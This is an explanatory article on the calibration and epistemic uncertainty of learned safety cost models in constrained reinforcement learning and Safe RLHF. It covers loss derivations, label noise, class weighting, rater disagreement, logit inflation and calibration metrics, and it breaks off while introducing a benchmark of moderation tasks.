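# Calibration and Epistemic Uncertainty of Learned Safety Cost Models

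## What does a cost model predict?

A cost model is a function that scores how harmful something is, such as a robot's state, a stretch of its behaviour or a response from a language model. It learns the scores from examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. Engineers use cost models in constrained reinforcement learning, where a system learns a task by trial and reward while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. If the scores are wrong, the system can keep its measured harm under the limit and still do more harm than its designers meant to allow. Researchers therefore study calibration, which is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match how often people judge things harmful, and epistemic uncertainty, which is how much doubt the labels leave about what the scores should be.

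### Policies, costs and limits

A policy is the rule by which the learning system picks what to do. For a robot it gives a probability to each action in each state, and for a language model a probability to each response to a prompt. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost: at each step $t$ the system is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, and incurs a cost $c(s_t,a_t)$ alongside its reward. The task is then

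$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b .$$

Here $J_r$ is the same kind of sum taken over rewards, $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, and $b$ is the budget. The inequality is the safety constraint. It limits an average over runs, so a policy can satisfy it even if some runs have a total cost far above $b$.

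Most algorithms handle the constraint by putting a price on cost. They solve

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-b\big),$$

where the price $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two updates. The policy improves on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and then $\lambda$ goes up if the average cost exceeds the budget and down if it falls short.

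All of this requires a cost function. Simulators often supply one, but in many settings nobody can write it down. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, give the example of self-driving, where the function would have to penalize aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes while accounting for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. They instead learn the function from feedback, and cost models for language models are based on the same idea.

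### The Safe RLHF cost model

Much of the later work on constrained language models starts from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model against a score learned from human judgements. *Safe RLHF* splits that score in two, using a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

The labels follow a scheme that *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes for a public dataset. Raters check each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm, and label the pair safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank several answers to the same question by harmlessness, and must rank every safe answer above every harmful one. Dai and colleagues write the safety label as $s=+1$ for harmful and $s=-1$ for harmless.

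The cost model itself is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number $C(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(x,y_w)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y_l)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset. The symbol $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

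The first term in the formula is the ranking term, which uses the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the probability that a rater ranks one item above another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave this term unchanged, so rankings alone cannot determine which score separates harmless items from harmful ones.

The two classification terms supply that location. If a response has the label $+1$, its term is small when $C$ is large and positive; if it has the label $-1$, the term is small when $C$ is large and negative. Dai and colleagues justify this with an imaginary response $y_0$ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has cost zero. To call $y$ harmful is then to rank it above $y_0$, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of doing so:

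$$\sigma\big(C(x,y)-C(x,y_0)\big)=\sigma\big(C(x,y)\big).$$

Calling $y$ harmless means ranking it below the border response $y_0$, which nobody has to write. The predicted probability of this label is $\sigma(-C(x,y)) = 1-\sigma(C(x,y))$, so $\sigma(C(x,y))$ is the predicted probability of harm. The raw cost $C$ is the logit of that probability, or the logarithm of the predicted odds. A cost of 0 means a 50% probability of harm, 2.2 means 90%, and −3 means a little under 5%.

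*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) makes this reading an explicit assumption about raters. It assumes that a rater labels a response unsafe with probability $\sigma(c^*)$, where $c^*$ is the true cost, and that the same $c^*$ governs how raters compare responses. This is a fairly strong assumption, because one scale has to explain both how often raters label a response unsafe and how consistently they rank it against others.

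A plain binary classifier reaches the same reading by a shorter route. Without the ranking term, and with $p=\sigma(C)$ and a label $h$ of 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, what remains is binary cross-entropy:

$$-h\log p-(1-h)\log(1-p).$$

The expected value of this loss reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, a standard result that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) restates. A flexible enough classifier with unlimited labels would therefore predict the share of raters who call each response harmful. Real classifiers have limited flexibility and limited labels, and the ranking term in the Safe RLHF loss can pull the scores away from this target even when data are plentiful.

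Dai and colleagues compared their cost model, which includes a ranking term, with one that used a safety classifier's logits as the cost signal. GPT-4 judged that the classifier version improved the policy's harmlessness much less. Their explanation is that rankings give the policy a direction to improve in, while the safety labels let the algorithm balance harm against helpfulness. The comparison is evidence about how useful the training signal is, but it did not test whether either model's probabilities were right.

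Dai and colleagues wanted to require $C\le 0$ for every response during training, but found this impractical and instead limited the average of $C$ over the policy's responses. This is an average of logits, not of probabilities. They set the limit at 0 in the first of three rounds and at −3 in the other two. Raters judged 53.08% of the starting model's responses to their evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Each round used new labels and a newly trained cost model, so the drop does not show that one fixed cost model would have been enough.

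### Classifiers of unsafe states

Control tasks use similar classifiers, but methods differ in how they use the predicted probability. In Chirra and colleagues' method, an evaluator views segments of a simulated robot's or car's trajectory and marks a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Each state gets its segment's label, and a network is trained on these noisy labels with cross-entropy loss. At the optimum, the predicted probability that a state is safe equals the fraction of its labelled appearances that were in safe segments. The algorithm thresholds this probability at one half and outputs a cost of 0 or 1.

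Here the classifier predicts the labels of the segments a state appears in, rather than whether the state itself is safe. Suppose a harmless stretch of road leads up to a dangerous junction, and six of its ten labelled appearances are in unsafe segments. A perfect classifier gives the stretch a 40% probability of being safe, so it counts as unsafe after thresholding. That probability matches the segment labels, but the resulting classification of the state is wrong. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough labels to cover every state, such errors can only make the inferred cost higher than the true cost, so a policy that stays within budget on the inferred cost also does so on the true cost. The proof does not cover states that appear in no labelled segment, because the optimal estimate for them is undefined.

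In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) use the predicted probability directly. They label whole trajectories safe or unsafe and require that at least 90% of the policy's trajectories be safe. The true labels of new trajectories are unknown during training, so they estimate the share of safe ones by the average predicted probability of safety. This estimate is sound if the predictions are right on average over the trajectories that the current policy produces. Low and Kumar argue that the approximation improves as the training sample grows, but a larger sample helps to the extent that it resembles those trajectories.

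### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A cost model is perfectly calibrated if, among all items to which it gives the probability $p$, a fraction $p$ really do get the label harmful:

$$\Pr\big(\text{harmful}\;\big|\;\sigma(C)=p\big)=p\quad\text{for every } p\in[0,1].$$

Guo and colleagues state the calibration condition for a classifier's confidence in its predicted label; the version above applies it to the harm label. The probability on the left depends on which items the model scores. For a cost model, these are normally outputs of the reference policy, whose responses the raters labelled. Calibration on those outputs does not by itself imply calibration on another policy's outputs.

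Accuracy is the share of items that land on the correct side of a cut-off, usually 50%. Ranking ability is the tendency to score more harmful items above less harmful ones. A model can have both and still be badly calibrated, as an invented case with 1,000 responses makes plain:

| Group of responses | Number | Share that raters call harmful | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 800 | 2% | 0.5% |
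| Borderline advice | 150 | 20% | 5% |
| Explicit instructions | 50 | 80% | 60% |

The model ranks the groups in the correct order. With a 50% cut-off, it flags only the explicit instructions and classifies an expected 944 responses correctly. A second model that predicted 2%, 20% and 80% would give the same ranking, flags and expected accuracy. But the first model predicts an average harm rate of 4.15%, while raters would call 8.6% of the responses harmful. With a limit of 5%, relying on the first model would mean accepting a policy that far exceeds the limit.

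Conversely, a model that gave every response a probability of 8.6% would be perfectly calibrated on this set but could not distinguish one response from another.

Real classifiers can also rank decently but be poorly calibrated. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, audited a commercial moderation model on 142,658 online comments, each with the fraction of raters who had called it toxic. The model scored a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen non-toxic one 79% of the time, which is decent for a model that wasn't trained on these labels. But when it gave comments a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called them toxic. This model predicted too much harm, the opposite of the errors in the table. The published tests of the Safe RLHF cost model don't measure its calibration. Dai and colleagues report that the first-round model ranked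 74.47% of test pairs correctly and classified 95.62% of responses correctly.

### Why a limit needs magnitudes

Poor calibration does little harm when a score is used only to rank responses. If a system generates ten responses and keeps the one with the highest score, any distortion that preserves their order leaves the choice unchanged. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) builds on this to argue that reward models need order consistency but not calibrated probabilities. When a policy is trained to maximize its average reward, the relative sizes of the differences between rewards also matter, but adding 5 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

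Adding 5 to every cost while keeping the budget fixed changes which policies are allowed. The constraint compares an average with a fixed number, so both the zero point and the scale of the costs matter. In the table's example, the average predicted harm rate is 4.15%, below the 5% limit, so the algorithm would lower the multiplier $\lambda$, weakening the penalty on harm even though the true rate is 8.6%. If the model overpredicts harm, $\lambda$ rises, and the policy earns less reward because it avoids responses that raters would have accepted.

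Fixing the penalty weight in advance would avoid the problem, because a constant added to every cost then has no effect on the comparison between policies. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 and found all of them worse than the adjustable multiplier at combining helpfulness with harmlessness. A fixed weight also doesn't enforce any particular limit. The adjustable multiplier ties training to a stated level of harm, so it depends on the cost model predicting the level of harm correctly.

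Du and colleagues train the policy on rankings and set the multiplier separately. For the multiplier, they propose sampling responses from the current policy, asking raters several times whether each is safe, and converting the observed frequencies into costs with the inverse of the logistic function. This method bases the level of the costs on human judgments, but it is expensive. In their experiments, they either fixed the multiplier by hand or took the level from the cost model released by Dai and colleagues.

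### Two reasons for a prediction of 50%

If a cost model is calibrated, half of the responses it scores at 50% are labeled harmful. Raters may be evenly split on each of these responses, or they may all agree that a particular half would be harmful and the rest fine, while the model fails to distinguish them. The model is calibrated in both cases, but the two problems need very different remedies.

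The split among raters is aleatoric uncertainty, which *JUCAL* (2026) defines as the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew the true probability of each label. Sarcasm causes a good deal of it. In Yadav's data, one comment thanked another user for demonstrating the lack of a functioning brain, and 59% of the raters called it toxic. The ideal prediction for that comment is 59%, and more labels of the same kind would only confirm it. Raters also disagree about the safety of model responses. Ji and colleagues report that raters agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe and 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful.

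Disagreement also limits what a predicted probability of harm can mean. Yadav cautions that a rater fraction near one half reflects a split over contested values, not a 50% chance of an objective mistake. The safest reading of $\sigma(C)$ is the chance that a rater from the same pool would apply the label. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) separates the disagreement that disappears once a model has information about a rater's values from the disagreement that remains, so not all of it is irreducible in every sense. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that when a model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, some authors count the resulting error as aleatoric and others do not. For a cost model with a fixed pool of raters and no information about them individually, their disagreement is irreducible noise.

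Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the true probability itself. Suppose raters have labelled thousands of English answers about household chemicals but none in Swahili. They might agree completely about a given Swahili answer, but the training labels don't determine what the cost model will output for it. Labelling Swahili answers would resolve this uncertainty.

Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, so the common textbook definition of it as the part that more data removes is too loose. Young (2026) shows this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. There are two regions, and a hidden fair coin determines the label in region 1. All the training data come from region 0, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the hidden coin. More labels from region 0 therefore don't reduce the uncertainty about the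 label in region 1, but a single label from region 1 removes it. For a cost model, region 0 corresponds to whatever the reference policy tends to produce. Chirra and colleagues address the same concern in control tasks by showing the evaluator a new trajectory only if it contains enough states that no earlier feedback has covered.

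## Why do cost models come out of training miscalibrated?

More labels from neglected regions reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they don't fix systematic rater mistakes or a training loss that is minimized by something other than the true probability. With either problem, a cost model converges to the wrong predictions even with unlimited labels. Several of the resulting errors follow simple formulas, so engineers can predict their size and sometimes reverse them. Below, $p$ is the true probability of harm and $q$ is the prediction of a perfectly fitted classifier, one with unlimited data and flexibility.

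### Mislabelled items

Suppose raters mark safe items as harmful at rate $a$ and harmful items as safe at rate $b$. An item can then get the label harmful in two ways: it is harmful and the rater notices, or it is safe and the rater makes a mistake. The classifier learns the sum of the two probabilities:

$$q=(1-b)\,p+a\,(1-p)=a+(1-a-b)\,p .$$

With $a=0.05$ and $b=0.2$, the model predicts 6.5% when the true probability of harm is 2%, and 65% when it is 80%. The prediction is right only at $p=a/(a+b)$, which is 20% here. It is too high when $p$ is lower and too low when $p$ is higher. Most responses from a fairly safe policy have a low probability of harm, so false alarms matter most. Even a policy that never caused harm would have a predicted harm rate of 5%, so no policy could meet a limit of 4%.

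Solving the formula for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p=\frac{q-a}{1-a-b}.$$

To use the correction, someone has to estimate $a$ and $b$ by checking a sample of labels against more careful judgements. When the probability is low, the result is very sensitive to $a$. If $a$ is really 5% but the estimate is 3%, the correction turns 6.5% into 4.5% instead of 2%.

The effect of label errors depends on how they divide between false alarms and missed harms, which an overall agreement rate does not show. Dai and colleagues checked at least a tenth of each batch of annotations and accepted the batch if they agreed with at least 90% of those they checked. Assuming that half the items in a batch that just passes are harmful, and that every disagreement is a rater's mistake about safety, the result still varies widely. If the mistakes fall evenly on harmful and harmless items, $a=b=0.1$ and a true 2%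 becomes 11.6%. If they are all false alarms, it becomes 21.6%, and if they are all missed harms, 1.6%.

The formula also assumes the same error rates for every item. Raters probably miss subtle harms more often than blatant ones, in which case a correction that uses average rates will be somewhat wrong for both.

### Class weights and base rates

Harmful examples are often scarce, so engineers may multiply their share of the loss by a weight $w$. The weighted loss for a label $h$ is $-w\,h\log q-(1-h)\log(1-q)$, and its expected value reaches its minimum at

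$$\frac{q}{1-q}=w\,\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \operatorname{logit}q=\operatorname{logit}p+\log w .$$

A weight of $w = 10$ adds $\log w \approx 2.3$ to every logit, which turns a true probability of 2% into a prediction of 17%. This shift leaves the ranking of items unchanged, so a ranking test would not reveal it. It is the easiest of the errors to undo, because the engineer who chose $w$ can subtract $\log w$ from each logit.

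Changing the mix of examples has the same effect. Suppose a fraction $\rho$ of the training items is harmful, but only a fraction $\pi$ of the items the model scores in use, and that harmful items have the same distribution in both sets, as do harmless ones. The logits are then too high by $\operatorname{logit}\rho-\operatorname{logit}\pi$. Ji and colleagues report that 55.36% of the safety labels in the larger BeaverTails dataset are unsafe. A high share is expected because the prompts come from red-teaming, where people deliberately try to provoke harmful answers. If 1% of responses in ordinary use were harmful, a model trained on that dataset would have logits 4.8 too high. A response it scored at 90% would have about a 7% probability of being harmful.

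The condition that the items be otherwise alike is hard to meet. The harm rate fell from 53.08% to 2.45% between the first and last models in Safe RLHF. If only the mix of harmful and safe responses had changed, the correction would be to subtract 3.8 from the cost model's scores. But a policy trained against a cost model stops producing the harmful responses that the cost model detects. The harmful responses that remain may already have scores that are too low, and subtracting 3.8 would lower them further.

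When mislabelling and weighting both distort a prediction, the order of the corrections matters. Mislabelling at the rates above turns a true probability of 2% into 6.5%, and a weight of 10 then turns 6.5% into 41%. Subtracting $\log w$ from the logit first and then correcting for mislabelling recovers the 2%, whereas the reverse order gives 8.5%.

### When raters disagree

The noise formula assumes that every item has a correct label. Agreement rates, such as the 81.68% for BeaverTails safety labels, cannot establish this. If that figure is the chance that two raters agree, it could mean that every item has a clear answer and each rater independently gets about 10% of them wrong, or that careful raters are split over contested items.

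If the disagreement is real, someone has to choose which kind of label to train the cost model on. A majority label records only which answer got the most votes, so it treats a 3–2 vote the same as a unanimous one. A soft label records the share of votes for each answer. The choice can affect nearly every item. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees et al., 2026) studied comments that five raters had graded for the severity of cyberbullying, and found that all five agreed on only 4.1% of them.

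Under soft labels, the "probability of harm" is the chance that a randomly chosen rater would call the item harmful. Under majority labels, it is the chance that most of a panel would. If each of $n$ raters independently objects with probability $p$, with $n$ odd, the second quantity is

$$q=\sum_{k>n/2}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

| Share of raters who would object | Soft label | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
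|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.008% | about 0% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% | about 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 2% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | about 100% |

Majority voting pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, and a larger panel pushes them further. Both the majority label and the share of raters who object are reasonable targets, but a 5% limit on harm allows very different policies under each. With majority labels, a policy could always give answers that a fifth of raters would object to and have a predicted harm rate of only 6%, or practically zero with a large panel. Inverting the majority-vote formula could recover the shares, but not reliably at the low end, where a 2% share becomes a probability of 0.008% and no classifier is that precise. A held-out sample with individual votes is a better basis for correction.

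The choice can matter a lot for conversations with chatbots. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected 104 usable ratings for each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. Raters called the conversation unsafe in 33% of the ratings and were unsure in another 6%, so even the average share of harm depends on how one counts the unsure ratings. Safety experts also labelled each conversation. In 30% of the conversations the expert label was unsafe while the crowd majority's was safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. A model that predicted the crowd majority perfectly would therefore miss the harm that the experts saw in that 30%.

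Soft labels would preserve the minority's votes in those cases, but a vote share isn't necessarily the probability that an expert would object. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains that a vote share can be read as a probability only if it matches how often the answer is correct. For example, answers that receive 60% of the votes must be correct 60% of the time. Careless votes also count towards the share. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast, and acknowledge that separating sincere differences of opinion from rater error needs more research.

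Language models also disagree when used as raters. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of them gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails samples. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a dataset for training guard models (models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe), combines the verdicts of three judge models into five levels and reserves the two extremes for unanimous verdicts. These levels retain more information than a majority vote, but they reflect how often the judge models disagree, which may differ from how often people do.

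The choice of target also determines what counts as a calibration error. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) computed ECE for an ideal classifier that reports the exact share of votes each label received. They used data from language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), with 100 votes per item and a deliberate selection of borderline cases. The ideal classifier's top answer always matched the majority label, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was about 75%. Its ECE was therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary fine-tuned language model. By the same logic, a cost model that predicts rater shares perfectly would fail a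 calibration test against majority labels.

It is less clear whether a model has to be trained on soft labels to predict rater shares well. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels because the distribution of votes estimates the true probabilities better than any single vote. But on three datasets covering severity, abuse and irony, Bisharat and colleagues got most of the improvement by taking a model trained on majority votes and adjusting its probabilities afterward. Soft-label training added only a little more. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that a soft-label model did not significantly outperform one trained on majority votes on hate-speech posts that annotators disagreed about.

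Rescaling a model's logits may match retraining and still leave its predictions far from the rater shares. When Baan and colleagues rescaled their language model's logits, its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the rater shares, on a scale from 0 to 1, only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. They did not test a model trained on the shares, so their result doesn't contradict the one from Bisharat and colleagues.

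Training on each rater's label as a separate example amounts to using soft labels, because the average cross-entropy over an item's labels equals the cross-entropy against the share of raters who chose each label. The larger BeaverTails dataset has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs. A classifier trained on all of these labels is trained to predict rater shares, while one trained on a single majority-vote label per pair is trained to predict only the majority's choice.

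### What the ranking term does

Rankings alone determine the differences between costs but not their zero point, so they don't determine the probabilities of harm either. Whether two responses have costs of −5 and −3 or 1 and 3, the probability that the second is ranked as more harmful is 88%. But when a sigmoid converts the costs to probabilities of harm, the first pair gives 0.7% and 4.7%, and the second gives 73% and 95%.

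Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so the ranking loss does not change if a constant is added to the costs of all responses to a prompt, and the constant can differ between prompts. A single correction applied to all prompts, estimated from a few labelled responses, could therefore be right on average but wrong for every prompt.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that rankings can overwhelm the classification terms in the Safe RLHF loss, so that a response labelled safe ends up with a positive cost. In their toy example, $y_1$ is very safe and has a fixed cost $C_1=-0.9$. The response $y_2$ also has the label safe, but raters consistently rank it as more harmful than $y_1$. With $N$ comparisons and $K$ classification terms, the part of the loss that involves $C_2$ is

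$$-N\log\sigma(C_2-C_1)-K\log\sigma(-C_2),$$

and its minimum satisfies

$$\sigma(C_2)=\frac{N}{K}\,\sigma(C_1-C_2).$$

The ranking term pushes $C_2$ up and the classification term pushes it down. Pandit and colleagues count one classification term per response and one ranking term per pair. Five responses form ten pairs, so $N/K=2$, which gives a $C_2$ of about 0.1. The model then predicts a probability of harm slightly above 50% for a response that raters label safe. More responses would make the imbalance worse, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses.

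In Dai and colleagues' published loss, each pair instead contributes one ranking term and two classification terms, one for each response, so a response that appears in four pairs has its safety label counted four times. In the toy example, this gives $N=K$ and $C_2=-0.45$, halfway between $C_1$ and zero. The sign is now right, but the predicted probability that the response is unsafe is 39%, still much too high for a response that raters consistently call safe. The cost becomes positive only if $N/K$ exceeds about 1.73.

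Even the 39% depends on holding $C_1$ fixed, but in real training both costs can move. Both responses are labeled safe and raters always rank them the same way, so for any ratio of $N$ to $K$, the loss keeps falling as both costs decrease, provided $C_1$ decreases faster than $C_2$. The example therefore does not show that the full loss gives safe responses costs above zero.

The ranking term can still distort probabilities if raters rank responses more consistently than their safety labels imply. Suppose they call one response harmful 4% of the time and another 2%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, costs that match these rates imply that 67% of raters would rank the first as more harmful. If 95% actually do, the model minimizes the loss for this pair, with each safety label counted once, by predicting 5.6% and 0.4%. The ranking term pushes the two predictions apart but leaves their average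 at 3%.

The average predicted probability still matches the average label because adding a constant to every cost changes only the classification terms, not the ranking terms, and the classification terms are minimized over that constant when the two averages are equal. This holds only on the training data, and only if the model can adjust the constant freely, training reaches the minimum, and the loss contains no other terms. But Safe RLHF limits the average cost, not the average probability. In the example, the average cost falls from −3.5 to −4.2, so a policy that gave these two responses equally often would look safer than it is.

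Pandit and colleagues dropped the ranking term. They trained a cost model with binary cross-entropy on 2,500 prompt-response pairs. They labelled anything that could assist malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. They compared this model with the Safe RLHF cost model on a Safe RLHF policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The new model classified 786 responses as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of them. The Safe RLHF model classified only 94 as safe, 86 of them correctly, so it must have flagged at least 628 safe responses as harmful.

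That is severe overprediction, but it is weak evidence against the ranking term in particular, because the two models also differed in their training data. Dai and colleagues' first cost model classified 95.62% of their own test responses correctly, which would be hard to explain if the loss routinely pushed safe responses above zero. Different base rates could have contributed to the overprediction, as could oversensitivity to words like "dangerous", of which Pandit and colleagues give several examples. Dropping the ranking term also has a drawback, since Dai and colleagues found that a plain classifier gave the policy a less useful training signal. One could instead keep the rankings and refit the zero and scale of the costs on held-out safety labels, but this cannot correct distortions that vary between items.

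### Training on separable data

Cross-entropy has a finite best logit only if similar items have mixed labels. If a network can completely separate the harmful training items from the harmless ones, doubling every logit always lowers the loss. For example, a harmless item with a cost of −3 adds 0.049 to the loss, while the same item at −6 adds 0.0025. Continued training therefore keeps inflating the logits.

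Large networks can fit every label in a training set, even where the true probability of a harmful label lies between 0 and 1. If raters call a certain kind of response harmful 10% of the time, and the training set contains ten such responses with one label each, there is a 35% chance that none is labelled harmful. The network then fits the labels perfectly by predicting 0% for all ten. If one is labelled harmful, the network may identify it by some incidental phrase and still push its predictions for the other nine towards zero. New responses of this kind will then tend to score near 0 or near 1, although raters would call one in ten harmful.

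Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the log loss of the image classifiers they studied could rise on held-out data while the error rate was still falling, because growing logits make a classifier more confident in its mistakes without changing which answers it gets right. In 2026, Bisharat and colleagues still described modern neural classifiers as often overconfident.

Inflated logits push a cost model's probabilities of harm toward 0 and 1. Doubling a correct logit, for example, turns 2% into 0.04% and 80% into 94%. Inflation also weakens a limit on the average cost. If the model doubles every cost, a policy whose correct costs average −1.5 meets the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds. A response with a correct cost of −1.5 has an 18% probability of harm, compared with 5% at −3.

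The simplest precaution is to stop training when the held-out log loss starts to rise, even if accuracy is still improving. Dai and colleagues trained their cost models for only two passes over the data. In the second and third rounds they also added a penalty of 0.01 times the squared cost, which stops the logits from growing without limit but introduces an error of its own. For a plain classifier with this penalty on each item, the minimum satisfies

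$$\sigma(C)+0.02\,C=p .$$

A true probability of 2% then gives a cost of −2.57, or a predicted probability of about 7%, and an item that nobody would call harmful still gets 5.6%. Evaluating the left-hand side at the model's cost recovers $p$ exactly if the fit is perfect, but only roughly for a real network, because its items share parameters. The Safe RLHF loss also has a ranking term, so its exact numbers differ. If a model were trained with only rankings and this penalty, the penalty would set the zero point by centring the costs for each prompt around 0, and one of two harmless responses would get a positive cost.

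Soft labels restrain the logits without an added penalty wherever raters disagree. If one rater in five objects, the best cost is −1.39, and going lower increases the loss. In Bisharat and colleagues' severity data, this would restrain the logits for the 95.9% of comments on which raters were split, but training would still push the logits for unanimous comments away from zero. Label smoothing restrains those too, by moving a small fixed amount of probability from the recorded label to the alternatives. With two labels and 5% moved, the mislabelling formula applies with $a=b=0.05$, so a true 2% becomes 6.8%, and the same inverse recovers the 2%.

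## How well calibrated are existing safety classifiers?

Label errors, class weights and inflated logits each distort probabilities according to a formula, but a real classifier usually has several of these problems at once, and nobody knows their sizes in advance. Researchers therefore measure calibration by comparing the classifier's probabilities with labels held out from training. Public audits cover dedicated guard models and general-purpose language models used as moderators. Most report large calibration errors, but they rarely examine the low probabilities that matter for a policy under a strict cost limit.

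### Measures of calibration

A reliability diagram shows calibration at a glance. The researcher sorts predictions into bins and plots one point per bin, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. ECE reduces the diagram to one number. For the probability of harm it is

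$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\bar h_m-\bar p_m\big| ,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ items, $\bar p_m$ is their average predicted probability of harm, and $\bar h_m$ is the share that raters labelled harmful.

Take the invented model from the first section, which gave 0.5% to 800 ordinary answers, 5% to 150 pieces of borderline advice and 60% to 50 sets of explicit instructions. The true shares were 2%, 20% and 80%. With ten bins of equal width, only two contain anything:

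| Bin | Responses | Average prediction | Share harmful | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 950 | 1.2% | 4.8% | 3.6 points | 3.45 points |
| 50–60% | 50 | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 1 point |

The ECE is 4.45 points, or about 0.045. The lower bin now includes the borderline advice, which hides the 15-point gap for that advice. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. If half the items in the lowest bin have a prediction of 1% and a true rate of 4%, and the other half have a prediction of 9% and a true rate of 6%, the average prediction and the average true rate are both 5%, so the gap is zero.

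Safety audits usually compute ECE on the model's confidence in its chosen label rather than on its predicted probability of harm. A 5% probability of harm becomes 95% confidence in the label "harmless", which is compared with the model's accuracy. Predictions of 5% and 95% then share a bin, so their errors can also cancel each other. Suppose a model gives 100 responses a 10% probability of harm and raters label 20 of them harmful, while it gives another 100 responses a 90% probability and raters label all of them harmful. Its accuracy is 80% on the first group and 100% on the second. The average accuracy matches the 90% confidence, so the ECE is zero, even though the model predicts a harm rate of 50% and the true rate is 60%.

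If the bins are symmetric around 50%, the ECE for the probability of harm is never lower than the ECE for confidence on the same items. Audits that report the ECE for confidence therefore, if anything, understate the calibration error of a model intended for use in a safety constraint.

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. Log loss is the binary cross-entropy from the first section, averaged over the items. With $p_i$ for the predicted probability of harm and $h_i$ for a label of 1 or 0, the Brier score is the average squared error:

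$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_i (p_i-h_i)^2.$$

Like log loss, it has its lowest expected value when the predictions equal the true probabilities. Both scores also reward a model for telling items apart, as three models show on the same 1,000 responses:

| Predictions for the three groups | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 5%, 60% | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.214 |
| 2%, 20%, 80% (the true shares) | 0 | 0.048 | 0.179 |
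| 8.6% for every response | 0 | 0.079 | 0.293 |

The constant prediction has a perfect ECE but the worst Brier score and log loss, so those two scores don't measure calibration alone. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A harmful response adds 3.0 to the log loss before averaging if its predicted probability of harm is 5%, and 5.3 if it is 0.5%, while its Brier penalty can't exceed 1.

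Some audits also compute ECE separately on harmful and harmless items. This class-conditional ECE shows which kind of mistake a model makes confidently, but it isn't a test of calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model doesn't get zero. The second model in the table has a class-conditional ECE of about 0.37 on harmful items and 0.03 on harmless ones. It gives 800 responses a 2% chance of being harmful, and 16 of them are, so these predictions are calibrated as a group. But on those 16 responses, the model is 98% confident in the wrong label.

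### General-purpose models as moderators

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) converts seven public benchmarks into one task, in which a model decides whether to flag an item as unsafe. BeaverTails supplies question-answer pairs, and XSTest contrasts harmless prompts that sound dangerous with prompts that are dangerous. WildGuard contributes jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and Aegis covers a detailed safety taxonomy. The other three test for immoral actions (Ethics), offensive dialogue (ToxiChat) and implicit hostility towards groups (ToxiGen). Hu drew 198 to 200 items from each, about half of them harmful, and gave every model the same items.

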